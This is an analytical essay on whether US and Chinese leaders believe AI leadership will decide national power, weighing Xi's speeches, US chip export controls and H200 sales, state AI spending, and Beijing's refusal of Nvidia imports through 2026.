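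Beijing can want AGI without believing that it will be decisive. The plan is full of firm instructions but uses the cautious verb "explore" for AGI, and Qian notes that its executive summary doesn't mention AGI. She describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". The AGI that many Chinese scientists describe also fits poorly with the dominance doctrine. They expect human-level ability to come from machines that act in the physical world and learn from the results, which means building and running a great many robots. In Qian's account, this process is slower than software rewriting itself, so there is less reason to fear that a lead of a few months will become permanent. Zheng Nanning, who lectured to the Politburo in April 2025, holds a version of this view.

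Qian thinks circumstances partly explain the theory. Chinese companies are short of chips and strong in manufacturing, so a theory in which factories matter more than computing power suits them. She also warns against relying on vocabulary, because Chinese laboratories do much of the same work on self-improving systems as American ones without using the name. This makes it hard to judge from vocabulary how fast China is moving. Leaders' words are still evidence of what they believe, though, and the Five-Year Plan describes AGI as something to look into.

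### Whether Xi talks this way only about AI

Xi uses much of the same competitive language for other technologies and the digital economy, so his use of it for AI doesn't by itself show that he gives AI a special place in the struggle between states. At the Politburo's session on quantum technology in October 2020, he called for China to seize the "commanding heights" of international competition in that field (国际竞争制高点). A year later, at a session on the digital economy, he said that China must "seize the commanding heights of future development", according to *Politburo Discusses Digital Economy at Its Monthly 'Study Session' on October 18* from CCAS, an Indian research centre. In October 2019 he gave similar importance to blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind cryptocurrencies, saying it should be an "important breakthrough" for independent innovation in core technologies, according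 to CCAS's *Xi Jinping Presides Over Politburo Study Session*.

Xi was urging the Politburo to act on a new round of revolution in science and industry five years before the 2018 claim that AI was leading it. In September 2013, the Politburo held a study session outside the leadership compound for the first time, in Beijing's technology district. Xi told members to grasp the opportunity and said that they must not wait, look on or slacken (不能等待、不能观望、不能懈怠), as the Huanqiu article recalls.

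Anyone who knew this record would have expected Xi to call for taking the high ground in AI whether or not he thought AI was decisive. The phrase is therefore weak evidence of what he believes, about as weak as Putin's remark in Yaroslavl. The same is true of most of the stock vocabulary, including 先机 (early advantage) and 主动权 (the initiative).

In some statements, Xi has set AI apart, describing it as the technology that drives progress in other technologies and saying that it was changing international politics. The case for treating AI as special is therefore reasonable, but it rests on AI's effects across the whole economy.

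Xi has made a statement similar in form to Putin's claim that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Huanqiu quotes him as saying that whoever can grasp the opportunities of the new economy, such as big data and AI, has a finger on the pulse of the times (谁能把握大数据、人工智能等新经济发展机遇，谁就把准了时代脉搏). Xi's statement is about understanding the times rather than ruling the world, and it mentions AI alongside big data.

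### Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026

Xi gave a fuller account of his views on 17 July 2026, when he spoke in person for the first time at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. Outsiders had seen only summaries of his earlier remarks to the Politburo. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, calls the speech one of his most significant public statements on AI. His audience included foreigners as well as Chinese, so he had reason to sound like a statesman.

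Early in the speech Xi asked how people should get along with "thinking machines". He spoke of integration and collaboration between people and AI, and insisted that the technology stay under human control. Chinese officials have long used 可控, "controllable", which can refer to political control, network security or a preference for domestic suppliers. Xi now also used 失控, "loss of control". Arcesati knows of no earlier case of Xi applying the term to AI specifically, although he had used it in January at a study session on future technologies in general. A similar worry appeared in the 2017 plan, which called for international research on 机器人异化, literally "robot alienation", without explaining what this meant.

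The specialists disagree about how much this reveals. Arcesati thinks Xi's distinction between risks inherent in the technology (内生) and risks that follow from its use (衍生) may be a sign of concern about flaws in the models themselves. But she doubts that he shares the fear of superintelligence common among Western AI safety researchers. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, observes that leaders used to mention safety at the end of their remarks and now mention it near the start. She links the change to China's progress. In her account, officials thought extreme risks were remote when Chinese models lagged, but now that the models are near the frontier, a government that wants to lead has to address other countries' concerns. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

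If Xi does fear losing control of AI, he must think it could become very powerful. That would bring him closer to one premise of the dominance doctrine. But the doctrine also requires that a state can control the AI it builds and use it against others, and Xi didn't claim that.

Xi also repeated China's commitment to open-source AI. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, found this notable because models were becoming more expensive to train and more dangerous to release. She attributes the commitment to a desire for influence, since free Chinese models give Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, particularly where American models cost too much. Trump's AI Action Plan is based on a similar idea, that the country with the most users sets the standards. This reasoning is about gaining customers and influence, which rivals can also compete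 for.

Xi also said in the speech that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations or the "cultural uniqueness" of other nations. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks he aimed this line at developing countries. Seventeen months earlier, Vance had warned governments at the Paris summit that authoritarian states would use cheap technology to get inside their information systems. Each man told other countries that the rival country's AI would take away some of their independence, but neither said the loss would be permanent.

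## Do American chip policy and spending match the words?

American leaders can easily give speeches about winning. Decisions about chips are harder, because Chinese AI companies want American chips, American manufacturers want to sell them, and every sale adds to China's compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. A president who refuses gives up revenue and annoys Xi, who can retaliate. Companies bear most of the direct loss, which makes a refusal somewhat weaker evidence of what the president believes. China accounts for about 13% of the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026). But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person, so the president also bore some of the burden of refusing.

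Washington has changed direction several times since 2022.

| Date | Decision | China's access to compute |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden requires licences for advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Biden extends the limits to less powerful chips and more countries | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Biden's "diffusion" rule requires licences for chips worldwide | Tighter on paper; never enforced |
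| April 2025 | Trump blocks sales of Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| July and August 2025 | Trump lets H20 sales resume for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| November 2025 | Trump suspends controls on affiliates of blacklisted companies for a year | Looser |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Trump allows sales of the stronger H200 for 25% of the revenue | Looser |
| November 2026 | Trump's officials require licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

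### Biden's controls

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued two rules restricting China's access to advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, a legal commentary, explains that the rules aimed to deny China items that could help it modernise its armed forces. A year later the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave the same reason for tightening them.

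The 2022 limit depended partly on how quickly a chip exchanges data with other chips, so a manufacturer could comply by slowing that connection. In 2023 officials replaced this test with performance density, a measure of how much computing power a chip packs into its area. They also extended licence requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through intermediaries.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had described the aim in a speech a few weeks before the first controls. He said the United States used to try to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Someone who held the strong belief would want such a lead, but Sullivan's argument for it doesn't depend on AGI, and he made it before ChatGPT came out. According to Transformer, senior officials began to worry about AGI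 only after ChatGPT. The first controls therefore fit a familiar military worry, which is compatible with the weak sense.

The Biden administration's decision to keep the chip controls is better evidence of what it believed than its decision to introduce them. Xi regularly raised the controls in his talks with Biden, according to Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Biden did not trade them away. This is the longest-running sacrifice in the American record, and it counts against the idea that his officials talked about a technology race only because the talk was useful. It doesn't show whether they feared lasting Chinese dominance or simply a better-armed China.

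A week before leaving office, the administration went much further with its AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips throughout the world, with exemptions for some allies. The rule also put the trained parameters of advanced AI models under export control, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the rules would keep the most advanced AI away from foreign adversaries while sharing the benefits with partners. Nvidia called them "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025).

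The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule a week before leaving office. The rule controlled exports of AI models as well as chips, and it covered friendly countries as well as rivals, as we should expect if leaders mean what they say. But it is weaker evidence of their beliefs because the administration would not have to enforce it, argue with allies about it or answer to the companies that lost sales. Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce the rule.

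### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American rules so that it could keep selling to China. The Trump administration blocked it anyway in April 2025, but by July had reversed the decision. *Tech curbs?* (Singh, 2025) cites a Financial Times report that officials had told the bureau to hold back on tougher controls to protect trade talks and secure a meeting with Xi. Huang had lobbied against the ban, and China had restricted exports of rare earths and magnets, which American manufacturers need. Officials also did not act on a plan to blacklist more subsidiaries of Chinese chipmakers.

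Twenty security experts and former officials prepared a letter calling the H20 decision a "strategic mis-step". They argued that the H20 was better than the more tightly restricted H100 at inference, which means running a trained model. Inference matters for military use because an army with a trained model still needs chips to run it. Nvidia replied that the H20 would not improve anyone's military capabilities.

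A strong believer could have made this concession under pressure. Rare-earth magnets go into cars, missiles and aircraft, and a president might release a second-rate chip to get them back. The licence fee is harder to explain that way. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these Chinese sales in return for licences, according to UNN's *Trump announced talks between Nvidia and China after meeting with Xi Jinping*, which relays a CNN report. That share would not compensate for selling a chip that could help a rival gain permanent dominance, but it might well seem reasonable to a leader who sees chips as valuable goods with some security risk.

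Trump considered a bigger concession that autumn. Before meeting Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, he wanted to discuss Huang's request to sell China chips from Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation. The sales could have been worth tens of billions of dollars. Rubio and other senior advisers told him the sales would threaten national security, and he dropped the subject, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Officials Torpedoed Nvidia's Push to Export AI Chips to China*.

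The refusal is good evidence that several cabinet members took the danger seriously, because they opposed something the president was considering. It is weaker evidence about Trump, who gave way to near-unanimous advice. If he had believed that AI leadership decided everything, he would hardly have needed persuading to keep the best chips off the agenda.

After the summit, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies until 9 November 2026, with the option to extend. The rule had made it harder for blacklisted companies to buy through subsidiaries.

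### The H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. The H200 is from the generation just before Blackwell and is much stronger than the H20. Huang and David Sacks had lobbied for months before the announcement. This decision is better evidence of Trump's beliefs than the H20 reversal, because he and Xi had already agreed a truce in Busan and no new emergency forced him to act.

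The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the terms in January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, officials had refused licences for such chips by default. Now they would consider each application on its merits if the chip's processing speed and memory bandwidth fell below set limits. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who used them remotely.

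The exporter also had to show that American customers would not wait longer for their orders. It could send China no more than half as many units of a given chip as it had shipped for use in the United States. At that limit, China would get a third of the H200s shipped to the two countries.

The bureau wrote that it wanted to make sure China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". In 2022 Sullivan had asked for the largest possible lead, but under the new rule the United States need only stay ahead. Someone who thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive would care a great deal about the size of the gap, while a weak believer could accept a smaller one in return for revenue and good relations. The January rule is therefore quite strong evidence for the weak sense of the belief, despite its language about "technological superiority".

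Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records on 19 November 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and officials had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The approvals, issued between December 2025 and May 2026, covered the H200 and AMD's equivalent. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that they included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for about 31% of the approved chips.

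Few of the chips reached China. None had shipped by mid-May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia later said it had stopped sending H200s to China. Beijing's lack of enthusiasm for American chips was part of the reason.

The approvals are still good evidence of what American officials thought, since those who signed the licences could not count on the buyers to decline the chips. Sales of other chips to China also continued. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced products in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

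### The case for selling chips to a rival

Selling advanced chips to a rival seems inconsistent with the strong belief that AI leadership decides national power. But Huang and others who defend the sales say they keep Chinese companies tied to Nvidia's CUDA software, and so dependent on American chips. In their view, the sales also take customers from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which then lose some of the money and experience they need to improve. Nvidia said the H20 would "help America win the support of developers worldwide", and the AI Action Plan similarly argues that the country with the largest ecosystem wins.

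A strong believer could accept this argument if he thought the sales would hold back Chinese chipmaking more than they would help Chinese AI, and that Washington could cut off supplies before the decisive moment. But chips already delivered would keep working after an embargo, so Washington could threaten only future purchases.

How soon he expects AGI matters too. If it is two years away, the chips China buys now will help train the decisive models, and weakening Huawei in the 2030s will come too late to help. If it is 20 years away, a healthy Chinese chip industry might be the greater danger. The dependence argument therefore makes most sense to someone who expects a long contest or no decisive moment at all.

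The evidence that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on them is weak. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* points out that China already depends on American chips, which is why people smuggle them, and is investing heavily in its own industry anyway. The research firm TrendForce projects that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. Defenders of chip sales could reply that Washington's restrictions are causing this fall.

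The terms of the H200 rule also fit poorly with the argument for making Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia. That goal calls for selling them plenty of chips at a low price, but Trump's officials capped the quantity, took a quarter of the revenue and added tests and paperwork. Officials who feared Chinese AI above all would have sold nothing. The rule looks like a compromise between people who wanted different things, or a way to please Nvidia and Xi while telling critics that limits remained.

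### Limits that waited for good relations with Xi

Chinese companies can use American chips by renting them abroad. A company in Shanghai, for example, can train a model on a rented server in Malaysia without any chip entering China. Such rentals grew after the 2022 controls. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that they could account for a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, which relays a Nikkei Asia report. It forecasts nearly a third by the end of 2027, with another 7% from smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

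This was a large gap in the controls, and Trump was slow to close it. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, pushed for months for tougher limits, but Trump's courtship of Xi and advisers who disliked commercial warfare delayed them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Trump met Xi twice in that period, in Beijing in May and in Washington in September. Counting the freeze that the Financial Times reported in July 2025, the administration twice delayed controls on a technology that Trump says will decide who wins, because the delay helped his relations with Xi.

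However, Trump kept the main existing controls in 2026, and those from 2022 remained largely in place. At the September summit, Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that the US had taken all export controls that concerned national security "off the table". A leader who saw chips only as goods to sell would probably have used the summit to sell more of them. Trump seems to have been unwilling either to trade away the core controls or to add new ones that might harm relations with China.

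The new rule finally appeared on 16 November 2026, hours before he left for Asia to meet Xi again in Shenzhen. The Commerce Department issued it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect three days later, on the day of the Shenzhen summit.

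It has two main parts. One applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to a company headquartered in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, about the combined power of 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials add up the computing power of linked sites, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing one system between several buildings.

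This part of the rule can also cover chips that are already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator who begins serving a Chinese company on a large scale must get a licence, even if the hardware arrived years earlier. Operators who already have such customers have 90 days to get one.

The other part requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the end customer is, because officials see a higher risk that chips will leak from there to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet monthly reporting requirements, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia without a licence, but it still needs one to rent a large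 cluster of chips to a Chinese customer.

We would expect a government that takes the rivalry seriously to restrict third countries, and this rule reaches further into other countries' data centres than any earlier one that officials enforced. But officials will consider applications case by case, as The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes, so some Chinese customers may still get permission. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, and it formally cancels Biden's diffusion rule, including the control on model parameters.

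The threshold also fits oddly with the H200 approvals. In November officials treated 750 chips' worth of rented compute as enough to need a licence. Earlier in the year they had approved the delivery of 4,000 chips to China itself for BYD. That was the smallest of the four named orders, and more than five times the November amount.

The timing suggests other motives. Republicans had just lost both houses of Congress in the midterms. Huang had resigned on 12 November after admitting to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Her former employer, the Singapore company Megaspeed, faced allegations of passing restricted chips to China. GZERO Media describes the new rule as an attempt to calm the outcry without antagonising Beijing too much. A government with no settled belief would act much like this, tightening controls after a scare when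 it had been reluctant to do so before.

Trump himself didn't take a side. He told reporters that one view was "you don't want to insult China", that the other was to "do what you have to do", and that neither was wrong or right. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that within days he and Vance were pressing Nvidia's board to bring Huang back, and that it did so 11 days after his resignation. That helped a favoured businessman who wants to sell more chips to China, which fits the view that commercial interests drive policy. Trump may also have thought that the company most important to the American lead needed its founder.

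### Blackwells in two or three years

Trump told Fox News in Shenzhen that he would let Nvidia sell China its Blackwell chips in "two years or three years", because American companies would have something better by then. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* also reports that he called the H200s old and said Nvidia had not sold many of them.

This is close to the policy that Sullivan said Washington had abandoned in 2022, under which the United States keeps the newest chips and sells older ones. It can preserve a fairly steady gap between the best chip an American can buy and the best chip a Chinese customer can buy. It doesn't preserve a gap in total compute unless something also limits how many chips Chinese customers can buy, because they can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, though this uses more electricity and equipment.

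The remark is hard to reconcile with the dominance doctrine. A leader who held that doctrine would not promise his rival better chips for the years when the contest might be decided, unless perhaps he expected to have won by then. But Trump's reason was that the chips would be obsolete, and he seemed to assume that the competition would continue much as before, with each generation of chips replacing the last.

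On the other hand, Eastland reports that Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwells and the newer Vera Rubin chips out of China for now. He has kept that position through three summits with Xi in 2026, despite the money at stake. This suggests he thinks the newest chips have some special value, which is compatible with the weak sense, since most governments also refuse to sell a rival their newest fighter aircraft.

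Congress has become less willing to leave the matter to the president. By early December 2026 its leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence act, though both houses still had to pass it. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version as permanent. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips abroad, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by companies such as the Dutch firm ASML. The previous year Nvidia, with White House support, had led a lobbying campaign to remove a milder measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips.

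### Federal money and private money

The Manhattan Project gives an idea of what an emergency looks like in a budget. In its peak year it took about 0.4% of American national output, by the Congressional Research Service's estimate. The American economy now produces about $30 trillion a year, so an equal effort would cost

0.004 × $30 trillion = $120 billion a year

Federal spending on AI research is far below that. Outside the Defense Department, it was about $3 billion a year in Biden's last budgets. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer endorsed raising the figure to at least $32 billion a year, but Congress did not do so. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, but most of it was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. The biggest federal programme connected with AI hardware was the CHIPS Act of 2022, which provided about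 $52.7 billion over several years to revive American chip manufacturing. Congress passed it before ChatGPT's release, largely out of worry about supply shortages and dependence on factories in Taiwan.

Private companies pay for frontier AI development in the United States. The day after his second inauguration, Trump joined the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle at the White House as they announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres over four years. The largest American technology companies together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on computing for AI. A single company's annual data-centre budget can now be many times Washington's total spending on AI research.

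Low federal spending does not show that American leaders hold the weak belief. If companies will build the largest models with their own money, a president who thinks AI leadership will decide national power doesn't need to spend public money on them. He can help instead by speeding up permits and cutting taxes, and Trump has done both. The tax law he signed in July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment at once, which makes data centres cheaper to build, though the deduction also covers equipment unrelated to AI, such as tractors.

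A strong believer would still worry about control even if cost were not a concern. The people who built the first atomic bomb worked for the government, which decided who learned what and who got the bomb, but AI companies choose their own research priorities and sell to customers around the world. A leader who thought one of these companies was about to produce something that would end the rivalry between states would want a say, well before it was finished, in who could use it.

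In November 2024, the USCC called for a Manhattan Project on AGI, with the highest priority in American procurement. Congress did not fund one. In the defence policy act it passed a year later, it directed the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI, and report back.

### The Genesis Mission

Trump himself made the comparison with the Manhattan Project when he signed the Genesis Mission order on 24 November 2025. The order directed the Energy Department to build an "American Science and Security Platform" from the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories. Scientists are to use the platform to train AI models on government research data and to have AI agents propose and test hypotheses.

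The energy secretary had only 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. He had 270 days to show a first version of the platform working on at least one of them.

The order provided no money, because only Congress can appropriate it, and made the work subject to available funds. The July tax law had already set aside $150 million for the Energy Department to develop AI models for science. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million for the mission. That is about a quarter of 1% of the $120 billion a year that an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost. Nvidia earned more than seven times the December amount from China in a single quarter of 2026.

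Later budgets may add much more, and the laboratories already owned the supercomputers, so the announced sums understate the resources involved. But the mission's purpose also differs from what the USCC wanted. The mission applies AI to research in physics, energy and medicine, which makes sense if AI is a powerful general tool. The government has left private companies to compete for better models with their own money.

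### The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models

Chip controls limit what a rival can build, but they don't stop it from using models that American companies offer over the internet. In June 2026 foreign nationals lost access to Anthropic's most capable models, then regained it within weeks.

A nationality restriction like this one has precedents in American law and policy. Export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to their home country, and for decades the government has used citizenship to decide who may work on nuclear weapons. The restriction is closer to the nuclear practice than anything in the chip rules is. But it shuts out allies along with rivals, and many of the researchers and engineers at American AI companies are foreign citizens.

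If the government had kept such a restriction in place for a year, while allies complained and companies lost customers and staff, that would have been among the strongest evidence that American leaders mean what they say. The quick reversal suggests that the government thought the harm outweighed whatever the restriction was protecting, which fits the weak sense or a government without a settled belief. How much the reversal shows about Trump and his cabinet also depends on their part in the restriction, since a company can limit access to a new model for its own reasons, such as fear that hackers will misuse it.

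## Do Chinese spending and chip policy match the words?

Xi must decide how far to go to get computing power for China, which trails the United States in AI, while Trump decides how much to sell. If Xi holds the strong belief, he should treat China's shortage of compute as an emergency, fund the largest models first and buy chips from anyone who will sell them. But in 2026 his government put far more money into making chips than into AI, and it kept out most of the advanced American chips that Chinese companies had asked for.

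### What China spends

In April 2026, Chan told a House committee that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, he said. That averages more than $160 billion per company, about nine times Alibaba's yearly average of about $18 billion.

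This comparison includes only one Chinese company, and Chinese spending seems to have grown since. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story, reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow. The cards' combined list price is more than $35 billion, about two-thirds of what Alibaba had planned to spend in three years. The companies may never receive all the cards, but their willingness to pay that much for weaker hardware shows that they want more compute than they have.

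Xi does not set these companies' budgets, so state money is better evidence of what he believes. It is also harder to add up, because much of it passes through local governments. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, a summary of a working paper by Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire, describes China as an "investor-state". More than 2,000 government guidance funds buy shares in companies, and have put trillions of yuan into chips, robots and other favoured industries. Chan's figure of $138 billion for the newest national fund is the amount officials expected it to attract over time from local governments and private investors. The fund later started with about 100 billion yuan of registered capital. The table compares it with two other funds, whose figures are registered capital.

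| National fund | Size | Date | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital guidance fund | 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) expected in total | Announced March 2025 | Young companies in robotics, AI and other advanced fields, over 20 years |
| Third phase of the chip fund | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | May 2024 | Chip manufacturing and equipment |
| AI industry fund | 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) | January 2025 | AI companies and their suppliers |

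China's economy produces about $20 trillion a year, so an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project's peak year, 0.4% of national output, would cost

0.004 × $20 trillion = $80 billion a year

The whole AI industry fund would cover about five weeks of spending at the Manhattan Project rate. Beijing has put more money into chips. The USCC estimated in 2024 that state-led investment in them since 2014 had reached up to $197.5 billion, or roughly $20 billion a year, a quarter of the Manhattan Project rate. Chan told the committee that China has a "Manhattan Project-like program", but that its purpose is a largely self-sufficient chip industry. The 15th Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls, especially on semiconductors, but calls only for the country to "explore" paths to AGI.

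Semafor's *White House holds off on new China chip tariffs* relayed a Wall Street Journal report in December 2025 that Beijing was spending billions of dollars on domestic technology while large parts of the economy struggled. A government would be unlikely to spend that much unless it thought dependence on foreign chips was dangerous, but the danger need not involve AGI. China founded its two largest chip manufacturers in the 1990s and in 2000, and in 2014 set a goal of leading every major part of the industry by 2030. Chan attributes the recent urgency to American restrictions, first on Huawei in Trump's first term and then on the whole country from 2022. Chips also go into cars, phones and missiles, so a Chinese leader with no opinion about superintelligence would still have good reason to want China to make its own.

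### How much the chip shortage explains

Low Chinese spending on AI would be weak evidence that leaders are relaxed about it if companies could not buy the chips they wanted, and this is a serious objection to reading Alibaba's budget that way. Chan lists American export controls, weaker domestic chips and a shortage of investors' money as reasons Chinese laboratories work with less compute. China cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, so its manufacturers have to run older machines over the same layer several times. This ruins more chips and raises the cost of those that work. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China also blamed poor chipmaking equipment for China's weaker chips, its reliance on foreign cloud computing and its lagging models.

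The shortage of capital is a weaker excuse for the Chinese government than for the companies. The state had 2,000 investment funds and could have moved more money to its best laboratories. A leader who strongly believed that AI leadership decides national power, and knew China was behind, would have done so. The shortage of chips was a better excuse, because there was little point in offering a laboratory billions for hardware that Washington would not let it have. But from December 2025 Trump was willing to sell the H200, and American officials later approved more than 879,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers. It was then up to Beijing whether Chinese companies could buy them.

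### The H200s that Beijing kept out

Beijing had been discouraging purchases of Nvidia's products for some time. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security flaws in the H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. By September officials had told large firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip. In the first months after Trump cleared the H200 for sale to China, none arrived there.

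In July 2026 Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200 chips. Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Zafar (2026) reported in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* that the companies had asked for more than twice as many. Officials wanted them to use the H200s for training and to rely on Chinese chips for inference where possible. Feng (2026) wrote in *Game-changer?* that the purchases were meant to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", with self-sufficiency still the aim.

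The first H200 deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Beijing granted import licences case by case, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of the chips Washington had licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to one of CNA's sources. Two other CNA sources said about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports.

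The figure of 600,000 may be too high. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Chinese sales in its third quarter came from licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, according to *US report* (Stan, 2026). If Nvidia had sold the whole stockpile in that quarter, each chip would have cost only $4,000, but by the end of October an eight-chip H200 server was selling in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000. So Nvidia must have recorded most of the sales in other quarters, or the stockpile is smaller than the two sources said.

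Even a much smaller stockpile would be a large sacrifice. According to Chan's figures, Huawei and its competitor Cambricon planned to deliver a combined 1.25 million AI chips in 2026. If the Hong Kong number is right, the idle chips equal almost half of that, and Chinese chips can't yet match some of the H200's abilities. The price of an H200 server had tripled in a year, so Chinese companies had plenty of uses for the chips, but Beijing imposed the sacrifice on them anyway.

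Beijing's preference for Chinese chips also slows the spread of AI into everyday use, because hospitals and factories need chips for running models far more than for training them. In this case the government put self-reliance ahead of both adopting AI widely and advancing the frontier, although Western analysts often say that China puts adoption ahead of the frontier.

### Why a believer might still refuse the chips

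A government that believes the next few years will decide the contest should take every chip it can get while it builds its own factories, and worry about dependence later. Beijing's refusal is strong evidence that it doesn't believe this. But refusing would be reasonable for a government that firmly believes AI leadership decides national power and expects the decisive moment in 15 or 20 years. Every H200 that Alibaba buys is an order that Huawei loses, as American defenders of chip sales point out, and Washington could cut off supplies when they matter most, as it did with the H20 in April 2025. Such a government would accept slower progress now so that nobody can stop it later.

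An example with invented numbers shows how the refusal affects the two versions of the belief. Suppose an observer gives a 20% chance that Xi thinks AI will be decisive within a few years, a 20% chance that he thinks so but expects it much later, and a 60% chance that he thinks AI is important but not decisive. The observer estimates that leaders with these three beliefs would turn away the chips with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5. Multiplying and rescaling gives

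- decisive soon: 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.02, or about 5% of the total of 0.44
- decisive much later: 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12, or about 27%
- not decisive: 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30, or about 68%

The refusal almost rules out that Xi believes in an early decisive moment, but makes it a little more likely that he believes in a distant one. The chance that he holds the strong belief in either form therefore falls only from 40% to 32%. This estimate relies on a guess that a leader without the belief would refuse half the time, though a country that wants its own chip industry for ordinary economic reasons might well refuse.

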